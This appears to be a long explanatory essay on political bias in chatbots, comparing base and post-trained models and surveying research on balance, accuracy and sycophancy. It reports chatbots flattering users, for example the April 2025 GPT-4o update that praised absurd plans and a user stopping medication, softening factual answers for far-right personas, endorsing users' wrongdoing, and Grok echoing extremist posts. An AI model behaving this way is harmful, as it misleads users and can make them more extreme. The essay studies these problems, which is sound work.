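### When balance and accuracy conflict

A rule to be balanced and a rule to be accurate often lead to the same answer, but they conflict when many people believe something that the evidence contradicts. For example, many Republican voters have told pollsters that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election, but courts, recounts and Trump's own Justice Department found no fraud large enough to have changed the result.

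A chatbot following a simple rule of balance would set out the case for each side and leave the user to choose. If the rule were accuracy instead, it would say that fraud did not decide the election, and might explain why many people think it did. Training could favour either answer. A judge that looked only for balance might mark the accurate answer as slanted. Under the reward described above, that answer would then earn 2 points, while one that treated the claims as equally credible would earn 4.

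When accuracy and balance conflict, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both put accuracy first, and keep balance mainly for questions of value or real uncertainty. The executive order calls for both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority, so developers and agencies must decide for themselves whether an unqualified answer about the 2020 election is truthful or partisan.

Accuracy is less of a guide on questions of value, such as the death penalty, but a chatbot can still follow a rule of balance by describing the main positions and endorsing none.

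The two rules also protect different fringe views. A rule of balance protects a view if enough people hold it for the developer to count it as a side, so it helps the popular but unsupported claim about the 2020 election but not a rare view. A rule of accuracy protects any view the evidence supports, however few people hold it. Under a rule of balance, a chatbot in 1930 might have given Wegener's theory of moving continents a sentence near the end of an answer about geology. A rule of accuracy would have required the chatbot to judge his evidence, which a model trained mainly on his opponents' writings might have done badly.

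## Comparing models before and after post-training

The sampling account's fourth premise is that a post-trained chatbot expresses each view about as often as its base model would. Researchers can test this by asking both versions of a model the same questions, if the developer has released both. These comparisons mostly count against the premise, because post-trained models give far less varied answers than base models do. It is harder to say how far post-training shifts the political leaning of the answers, because the result depends heavily on the form of the question.

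### Scoring a model against an opinion poll

The best-known comparison uses OpinionQA, a test that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. The researchers show a model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. They set aside the refusal option and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1. They compare this distribution with the answers of all Pew's respondents, or of one of 60 social groups.

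The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10 per cent of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. With N options in order, the distance can't exceed N − 1, so the score for a question is

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A model's overall score is its average over all the questions, and 1 is a perfect match. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people say they worry about something "a great deal", 30 per cent "a fair amount", 20 per cent "not too much" and 10 per cent "not at all".

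| How the model answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as people | 0 | 1.00 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The score gives partial credit for near misses, which is why "a fair amount" does much better than "not at all". It also penalises certainty, so a model that always gives the public's most common answer scores lower here than one that picks at random.

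Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. The base models, including davinci, came closest to people with moderate views and low incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, including text-davinci-003, came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
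| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, matched every one of these groups less well. It moved towards liberals only in that its match with them worsened least. The matches worsened mainly because the model usually gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single option, and no large group of people is that uniform in its answers. Asked about Joe Biden, for example, it approved of him with a probability above 99 per cent. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, the model matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates well. They describe the result as close to a caricature of those groups.

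Narrowing and shift are hard to separate on a question with two answers, because a model can't settle on one answer without also moving its average. If a base model expressed approval of a president half the time and its successor did so 99 per cent of the time, the average would move from 0.5 to 0.99 and the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The two effects are easier to separate across many questions. A model that merely settled on whichever answer was already ahead would move left on some topics and right on others, so a lean in one direction on most topics needs a further cause. Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, but caution that nobody outside the company knows who rated its commercial models. Even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion,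 and AI21's model trained on feedback stayed close to the base models.

There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than post-training. The base models' higher scores may also be partly due to answers spread evenly across the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper that gave a census questionnaire to 43 models, found that their choices depended on the order and lettering of the options, with a preference for "A". Once the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to uniformly random, whatever the model's size or training data. As the worked example shows, random answers can get a respectable alignment score. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and got similar results, but that check can't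 distinguish a model that reflects a divided public from one that ignores the question.

### How much variety survives

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the lettered options by having models reply in their own words to 59 Pew questions about the economy. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The study compared three base models, Qwen3 14B and two sizes of OLMo 3, with their post-trained versions. The base models' replies were closer to the public's answers in every comparison. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, by a measure based on shared pairs of words, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

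But the base models matched public opinion only roughly. They came closer to it than an even spread over the options did in 20 of 21 comparisons when the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, but in only 11 when it gave none. This modestly supports the idea that a base model reproduces a mix of views, but the comparison was with poll respondents in 2019, whose mix of views may differ from the mix in the corpus. Six of the seven test conditions also had the model speak as a member of some group, such as Democrats or Protestants, so the results are mostly about role-play and only partly about the answers a neutral user would get.

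Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the loss of variety more directly. They had GPT-4o answer each question 50 times as the same imaginary person. For 57 per cent of the person-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. The model also failed at simpler tasks, choosing 42 in 78 per cent of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

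To find out which stage of training was responsible, they told models to pick between options with stated probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo 2, whose developer released every stage, this error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example dialogues, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. More training alone does not explain the rise. A version of Qwen2.5 given trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly code, did slightly better than its base model, while the instruction-trained version did far worse. A low temperature does not explain the error either. On some tasks GPT-4o favoured one option so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows no more than 2.

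These tasks were not political, so the results make it hard to argue that the narrowing in opinion surveys is specific to political questions, or that raters' politics must have caused it. One of the affected models, from Mistral, had learned from example dialogues without any RLHF. However, the base models also did poorly on several of the tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, three of the four starting models, most of them already post-trained, also gave too few different answers on every opinion survey tested, most severely on the World Values Survey.

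The same models can describe the range of public opinion even though their own answers don't reproduce it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans would divide on 100 survey questions, the error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of simulated people. Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that post-trained models were generally better than base models at estimating the public's answers. The information about who believes what remains after post-training, just as rare answers reappeared when researchers asked chatbots for lists.

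### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists noticed the missing variety when they tried to replace survey respondents with models. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly each felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. But if half the public rates a group at 20 out of 100 and half at 80, a model that answers 50 for everyone gets the average right but shows none of the disagreement. According to the literature review in *More Is Not More* (2026), simulated respondents vary less than real ones, even when the researcher gives each of them a realistic demographic profile.

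A model can also match the public's overall spread of answers while misrepresenting disagreement within groups. If every simulated Democrat answered 80 and every simulated Republican 20, the average and standard deviation could both match the public's, although no one disagreed with their own party. Grief-Albert and colleagues found this kind of distortion in post-trained models, where differences between groups were about twice as large as among real people. In the base models, they were about 70 per cent of their true size. A chatbot asked to speak for conservatives may therefore make them sound more alike, and further from liberals, than they are.

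*Machine Bias* (2025) reports strong bias and low variance on each topic it examined, with the bias changing randomly between topics. Narrowing without a consistent political lean should produce this pattern. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* had models fill in an entire election survey as imaginary respondents, then trained a classifier that distinguished them from real respondents with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

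### Inside one model, before and after

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the text and internal activity of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with those of the post-trained version, Instruct. Earlier work on Instruct had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from the activity in one of the model's layers. The probe's scores are typically positive for Republican tweets and negative for Democratic ones. Given a tweet from each party, it scores the Republican's higher about 93 per cent of the time.

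Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model tended to continue in the voice of whichever group the sentence named. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by praising free enterprise and limited government as the Foundation might, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union by writing as "we". When the sentence named no group, the base model still took sides, but not always the same side. It wrote that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege", but that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people".

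The Instruct model described the two organisations from outside and listed what each stands for. It called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and set out arguments for and against. The two versions gave much the same advice on the steak.

| Score on the probe's scale | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
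| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range is a fragile measure because one sentence, about the Heritage Foundation, sets the base model's highest score, nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Without that sentence, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, almost three times the Instruct model's.

The sampling account is about how much a model's answers to the same neutral question would vary, but the scores measure variation from one sentence to another. They suggest that post-training weakened the influence of context. The base model continued each opening as its likely author would have, while the Instruct model always wrote as the same careful assistant.

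To see what had changed inside the model, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into thousands of "features", a few of which are active at any moment. She picked out five features that responded to political talking points, such as attacks on Biden or calls for progressive legislation. In the base model they were occasionally active, sometimes on sentences with no political content, but in the Instruct model they were inactive on all 84 sentences. The Instruct model's average score is slightly on the Republican side, although its text did not lean right. About two-thirds of that score is a constant that comes from the tweets used to build the autoencoder. Most of the rest comes from one feature that responds to formal text with numbered points, a format that Republicans used more often in those tweets.

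Tam then strengthened individual features while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing their aims. She concludes that post-training cut the connection between the model's partisan knowledge and its output without removing the knowledge. The cut can't be complete, because she had earlier made the Instruct model reverse stances by pushing its activity along the probe's whole direction. At the strongest setting, that push moves the score by 12, compared with about 1.5 for the anti-Biden feature, so the Instruct model may just need a harder push than the base model.

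The study covers one model of modest size. Because the probe was trained on the Instruct model's activity, it places the base model's scores on a scale derived from the Instruct model, and Tam warns against reading those scores as partisanship. Llama 3.1's post-training used example dialogues, selection of highly rated answers and DPO, but no reinforcement learning, so models trained with RLHF might differ. Still, the texts themselves are clear evidence against the premise that post-training leaves the mix of views intact.

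### Forced choices and open answers

Tam's neutral texts seem to contradict a large literature that places chatbots left of centre. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and most of the questionnaires placed most of the chatbots on the left. Tam's explanation is that such tests rule out balanced answers. A respondent who must agree or disagree that the rich are too highly taxed can't reply that both sides have a point.

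Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already tested how the format affects models' answers. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had used prompts designed to make models choose. Without such prompts, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, the models argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22 and refused to answer in only 6. Some models did choose when pressed, for example when told that the user would otherwise lose their job, but the two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever did.

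Among models that did choose, small changes in wording changed the answers substantially. Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on the economic scale when asked for its "perspective" and −6.0, much further left, when asked how it "perceives" the statements. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". For both models, the largest difference in score between two wordings exceeded the test's estimate of the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

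Writing at length doesn't produce balance by itself. Röttger and colleagues also had the two models write blog posts and opinion pieces on the 62 statements, but still told them to take a clear stance. Only 5 per cent of a checked sample failed to agree or disagree. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the essays. The reverse never happened, which suggests that a tendency to choose "agree" whatever the statement was about had affected the multiple-choice scores. Most of the changes moved the models towards the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. Balance seems to appear when the model doesn't have to take a side, as with Tam's unfinished sentences.

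Rozado disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow. His chatbots' scores changed little between repetitions, even though he varied the words around each question, and they leaned the same way across models and tests. The two findings conflict less than the argument suggests, because both models in Röttger and colleagues' data stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, although their distance from the center varied.

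Later evidence also suggests that models' readiness to agree and being forced to choose an option do not fully explain the lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the format so that answers that ignored a statement's content would cancel out, and the larger post-trained models still leaned left and libertarian. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used 20 role-play scenarios instead of a questionnaire. On its scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

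A forced-choice question shows which side a model picks when it has to pick one. That is useful for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions, but few users ask questions that way. Open questions produce replies closer to what users receive. However, a balanced reply may still subtly favor one side through the order of its arguments or the care with which it states them, and it is weak evidence of the mix of views the model learned. If a chatbot leans left in the forced-choice test and gives both sides in the open one, both results can be accurate.

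### Base models near the centre

Rozado gave the same questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, and the left-wing lean appeared only in finished chatbots. This fits the post-training account, but Rozado calls the result inconclusive. The base models' scores were hardly distinguishable from those of randomly chosen answers. On average, 42 per cent of their replies were invalid, often because they made no sense. When the automatic grader assigned an answer, it matched Rozado's own reading only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the chatbots. He also allows that a lean acquired in pretraining could become visible only once a model has learned to answer questions.

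His later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), strengthens that possibility. Base models again looked centrist on questionnaires but showed a very mild left lean under three other methods. In Ceron and colleagues' study, the OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as its post-trained successors, but less strongly.

Rozado also showed that a little further training can change a model's political leaning. He fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one on left-leaning text, one on right-leaning text, and one on text that tries to reconcile the two sides. The left-leaning set had 7.6 million tokens and the right-leaning set 6.8 million, which is tiny compared with the trillions in a pretraining corpus. Each copy's questionnaire answers shifted as intended. The third, "depolarizing" copy and the base models both scored near the centre, but the copy gave moderate answers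 to most questions, while the base models gave scattered answers that cancelled out. The experiment shows that a developer could easily set a chatbot's politics after pretraining, but not that any developer of a mainstream chatbot meant to.

### Products as natural experiments

Commercial chatbots rarely come with a public base model, so researchers compare finished products with each other. These comparisons isolate the effect of post-training less well because models differ in their data, design and alignment at the same time, as Lyman et al. (2025) point out. The most informative cases are those where one of these probably stayed the same.

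Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz to five mainstream chatbots and two built for conservative audiences. ChatGPT and Llama answered and leaned left, as mainstream chatbots had in earlier studies. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer and added context, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, its immediate successor, usually declined or said that its choice was arbitrary. The balance of opinion in Anthropic's corpus probably did not change enough between the two versions to explain this difference, and Brookings suspects new safeguards.

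Arya, the chatbot from the social network Gab, landed in the most right-wing category of the Pew quiz. A company of Gab's size probably adapted an existing model, and if so, Arya's politics came from later training or instructions. The adaptation seems to have been crude, since Arya contradicted itself on 42.5 per cent of the questions when asked again and sometimes scrambled its answers, as in "agreeStrongly". Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet its answers were left of centre on both tests. Changing the sources a chatbot cites apparently need not change its positions, although many of the cited articles had little to do with the question.

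Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since Rozado's study, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings attributes the shift to fine-tuning. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk promised to fix the answer in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates.

Grok's posts praising Hitler came in the same month, on 8 July. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model that had restored outdated instructions for about 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said this made Grok echo extremist posts and that the underlying language model was not the cause. Outsiders can't check that account. Another possible cause is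 the published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI also withdrew, but it too was added after pretraining.

If xAI's account is right, Grok's weights were the same before, during and after those 16 hours, so the corpus can't explain the difference between its ordinary replies and its extremist ones. A defender of the sampling account could answer that an instruction is just more context. On this view, telling Grok to match the tone of an extremist's post works like the loaded prompts considered earlier, which can raise a view from 5 to 68 per cent of the answers without changing the mix the model learned.

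That reply preserves the claim about base models. But if a few sentences of instruction can change a chatbot's replies this much, its usual moderation depends on which instructions the developer chooses. The episode doesn't show whether Grok's ordinary, mainstream replies came from pretraining or post-training, since both had finished before the instructions changed and either could have produced them. It also doesn't show that the corpus was unimportant to the extremist replies, because Grok must have learned antisemitic language from human-written text.

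## Agreement with the user

A chatbot that gives strangers mainstream answers may still repeat a fringe view to someone who already holds it. Tests that report only an average will miss this. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that answers 8 to liberals and 2 to conservatives averages 5, the same as one that answers 5 to everybody. Timoneda (2026) makes this objection to average scores in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*.

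A chatbot can agree with a user about values, facts or feelings. Suppose a user writes that her town council is hiding the results of a water test, that she is frightened, and that clean water should come before all other spending. The chatbot could tell her that her fear is understandable, decline to rank the council's spending, and say that it knows of no evidence that anyone is hiding anything. Or it could accept the cover-up as fact and show no sympathy. Only the second reply endorses an unsupported claim, although a user may well take the sympathy in the first as confirmation of the cover-up.

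### Two possible sources

Preference data may be one source of this agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that, in a collection of human preferences, matching the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but it usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the answer that endorsed it.

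The other possible source of agreement is the corpus, where people often reply to those they agree with. In a hypothetical example, 70 per cent of the posts that state a fringe view appear on believers' forums, where 80 per cent of replies agree, and the rest appear elsewhere, where 10 per cent of replies agree. A model that reproduced these replies at the same rates would agree with a believer 59 per cent of the time, no matter how rare the view is in the whole corpus.

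The two sources can add to each other. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time and β is 0.1, preference training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, according to its formula. A base model that agreed with believers 59 per cent of the time would then agree 91 per cent of the time, and one that agreed 10 per cent of the time would rise to 45 per cent.

If sycophancy comes from the corpus, base models should already show it, most of all on subjects where people usually get friendly replies. If it comes from the preference data, it should grow during post-training and spread to subjects where human replies are hostile. The early evidence on base models is mixed. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that Anthropic's largest models repeated the views of a user described in the prompt more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research,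 and that base models did this about as much as models trained with RLHF. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist put Perez's political questions to OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size, although some post-trained versions were sycophantic.

Later evidence from personal advice favours post-training as the explanation for agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave chatbots posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the human consensus went against the poster, the chatbots took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. A model that copied the forum's replies would hardly ever have done so. The chatbots might have copied kinder text, such as letters between friends, but that wouldn't explain why they imitated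 those people instead of the forum's users.

The clearest case of a reward causing sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Users had posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and applauding a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a small user trial had both given good results. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

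Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation. If it is right, a change in post-training made a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people markedly more sycophantic within days. OpenAI describes the older reward as restraining a tendency the model already had, so the episode doesn't show that sycophancy began with this change.

Neither source of sycophancy supports the idea that sampling broad human text explains moderation. If sycophancy comes from the corpus, then sampling the corpus faithfully leads a model to repeat believers' own views to them.

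### Early tests and stated identities

In an early test of this tendency, Nehring and colleagues rewrote 333 tweets about climate change, feminism, abortion and atheism as statements to a chatbot, 199 in favour and 134 against. The five models they tested agreed on average about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios for individual models from 1.63 to 6.22. Godel, a small model from Microsoft, agreed with the statement that feminists are unstable and can't take criticism. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rejected the statement that religious people do not acknowledge scientific discoveries.

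The lower ratios are weak evidence of sycophancy. A model that firmly favoured all four causes and never adapted to the user would agree with 199 statements and disagree with 134, a ratio of 1.49. The ratio of 6.22 is much harder to explain this way. All five models are now obsolete, and each received only a single message.

Another approach is to ask the same question while changing what the user says about themselves. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions about the election and put each to 12 models in 22 versions, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They repeated this almost daily from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that they collected more than 16 million answers.

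The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared answers by measuring the distance between embeddings. Every model they analysed changed its answers to some extent when the stated identity changed. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most, and GPT-4's generally changed the least. GPT-4o's answers varied more with party than with other kinds of identity. Some of the variation was noise, because answers drifted even when the prompt stayed the same. But most models' answers varied more on questions about candidates and the meaning of the election than on factual questions about how it worked.

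A model's answers can differ between users without agreeing with them, and the published examples suggest something milder than agreement. When asked about healthcare as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered mostly the same topics for a Democrat and a Republican. The answer to the Republican started from Republican priorities and mentioned health savings accounts and tort reform, while the answer to the Democrat spent more words on expanding coverage. Cen and colleagues describe the differences as a matter of order, emphasis and wording. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), another study from that election, found that its three models did not adapt their stance and kept expressing pro-Biden views in conversation whatever the participant's politics.

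### Simulated users who argue back

People seldom tell a chatbot their party, but they do argue with it. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate users with five political identities, from a far-right populist to a left-wing anti-establishment activist. Each could take a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The simulated users debated immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT-4o and Grok over several turns, without ever naming their ideology, and the researchers repeated each combination 100 times. A simulated user ended the conversation with one codeword to signal that it had convinced the chatbot, or another to signal that it had given up.

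*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and that the effect was strongest for the extreme personas. In most conditions, the simulated users held their position in more than 85 per cent of conversations, and the confrontational ones hardly ever moved.

These percentages don't show that the chatbots adopted fringe views in most conversations. A language model playing an activist judged whether it had won, and its standard may have been low. Many of the positions were also mild enough for a moderate to accept. For example, the far-right persona believed that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act and that people have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot can agree with both without accepting that anyone stole an election or that vaccines are dangerous.

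The questions that followed each debate are more informative, because they were factual and worded the same for everyone. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said "no" to centrist and liberal personas more than 85 per cent of the time, but to the far-right persona only about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Grok's rate fell from about 75 to 65 per cent. The other answers usually mentioned concerns or allegations first and then said that investigations had found no evidence. Both chatbots said "no" to nearly everyone when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and neither changed its account of the main cause of global warming by much.

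On factual questions, the far-right persona mostly received a softer version of the mainstream answer, which differed from what other users received but was far from an endorsement. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers to the user when a question leaves room to hedge, but not when hedging would look like misinformation.

ChatGPT also adapted to the user on subjects that have little to do with politics. It recommended vegan and health-food restaurants to the left-wing activist much more often than to anyone else, and about two-thirds of its recommendations of George Orwell went to the far-right persona. A rater seems unlikely to have rewarded either choice as agreement. The researchers suggest that the restaurant pattern may come from cultural stereotypes in the training text. A chatbot may learn from post-training to please its user and from the training text what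 that user would like.

The researchers regard their estimates as an upper limit because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than real people do. They also looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, leaving out those in which the user asked for a particular political slant. They listed 60 pairs of terms that divide American partisans, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the language of users and chatbot from −1 (entirely liberal terms) to 1 (entirely conservative terms). Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in the chatbot's, even among conversations on the same subject.

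Repeating a user's vocabulary is at most a weak form of agreement. A chatbot that answers a question about "voter fraud" by saying there was very little of it uses the conservative term while rejecting the conservative claim. Base models also tend to reuse words from the text they continue, so preference training may not cause the repetition.

### Newer models

Timoneda's experiment, published in September 2026, covers more recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the opinion at random and kept the rest of the script the same. Two language models from different developers scored the replies, and he checked their scores against those of human coders. He counted a balanced answer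 that takes no position as a refusal.

The systems handled abortion very differently. GPT-5.5 took a position but shifted it towards the user's view. Gemma declined to take a position with any user. Grok shifted towards conservative users' views but gave liberal users centrist answers. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never with other users, and the positions it took with those conservatives did not shift towards their views.

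Timoneda treats the answers on two topics in the experiment, climate change and the moral status of Nazism, as settled. On both, five of the six systems kept their position with every user, including one who sympathised with the Nazi period. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. It also extended this accommodation to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

When the experiment asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question with nothing at stake, every system moved towards the user. Timoneda concludes that the systems are capable of agreeing with anyone and that their restraint on politics is a policy. This is good evidence for the post-training account, although firmness about the Nazis could begin in the corpus, since people who praise them online mostly get hostile replies outside their own forums. The contrast on abortion is harder to trace to the corpus, because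 leading developers train on broadly similar text and their systems still treated the same user in four different ways. Grok 3 had also accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

These results also suggest a limit to how far sycophancy undermines moderation. Opinions for and against legal abortion are common in the United States, so a chatbot that mirrors them is not spreading a fringe view. The rare or unsupported views in the experiment met the most resistance. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that in a Financial Times analysis of March 2026, every major chatbot nudged its users towards more moderate opinions, which would be surprising if chatbots mainly agreed with their users on most subjects. But developers have good reason to test their products on famous topics such as Nazism and climate change, and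 such testing would not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a private or obscure belief.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how talking to an agreeable chatbot affects people, using three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, another with one instructed to question it, and a third with GPT-4o with no added instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment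 used GPT-5 with 1,019 people and asked about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

After talking to the sycophantic chatbots, participants held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on both. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but judged the disagreeable ones highly biased. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots also raised participants' opinions of their own intelligence and empathy.

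The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated agreement on facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts that favoured or opposed the participant's view, and others only affirmed or disputed it. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. If this result holds, a chatbot could be warm without making its users more extreme, provided it did not select facts to suit them. The result also means that a chatbot can make users more extreme without saying anything false.

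Researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbots in these experiments to be sycophantic, so the results show the effects of agreement but not how much of it ordinary users receive. Participants rated ordinary partisan attitudes immediately after a brief conversation. The paper was still a preprint when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

The study of personal quarrels, published in *Science* in 2026, had a similar result, though it was not a replication. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, including when the user had deceived someone or broken the law. According to Fortune (2026), the experiments had just over 2,400 participants. Most read a scenario and imagined themselves in it, while others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who received sycophantic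 replies were more convinced they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship.

Both studies help explain why the problem persists. If people enjoy agreement and do not recognise it as bias, their ratings will reward it, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

### Delusions in long conversations

A language model's agreement with a user is most dangerous when the user's belief is private. Many people have rebutted famous conspiracy theories, but nobody has rebutted a theory that a user has just invented, and no developer will have written a rule about it.

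A chatbot that endorses everything could mislead even a reasonable person. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he has made an important discovery, and assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to endorse a real discovery as a mistaken one. Each endorsement then triples his odds, so his confidence should rise to 25 per cent after the first, 50 after the second, 75 after the third and 90 after the fourth. If the chatbot in fact endorses everything, its replies carry no information and he should have stayed at 10 per cent. The later endorsements would not count as fresh evidence in any case, because the chatbot produced them from a conversation that already contained the earlier ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies how sycophantic replies affect belief, and notes that the process it describes for maintaining a belief is consistent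 with psychologists' models of delusion.

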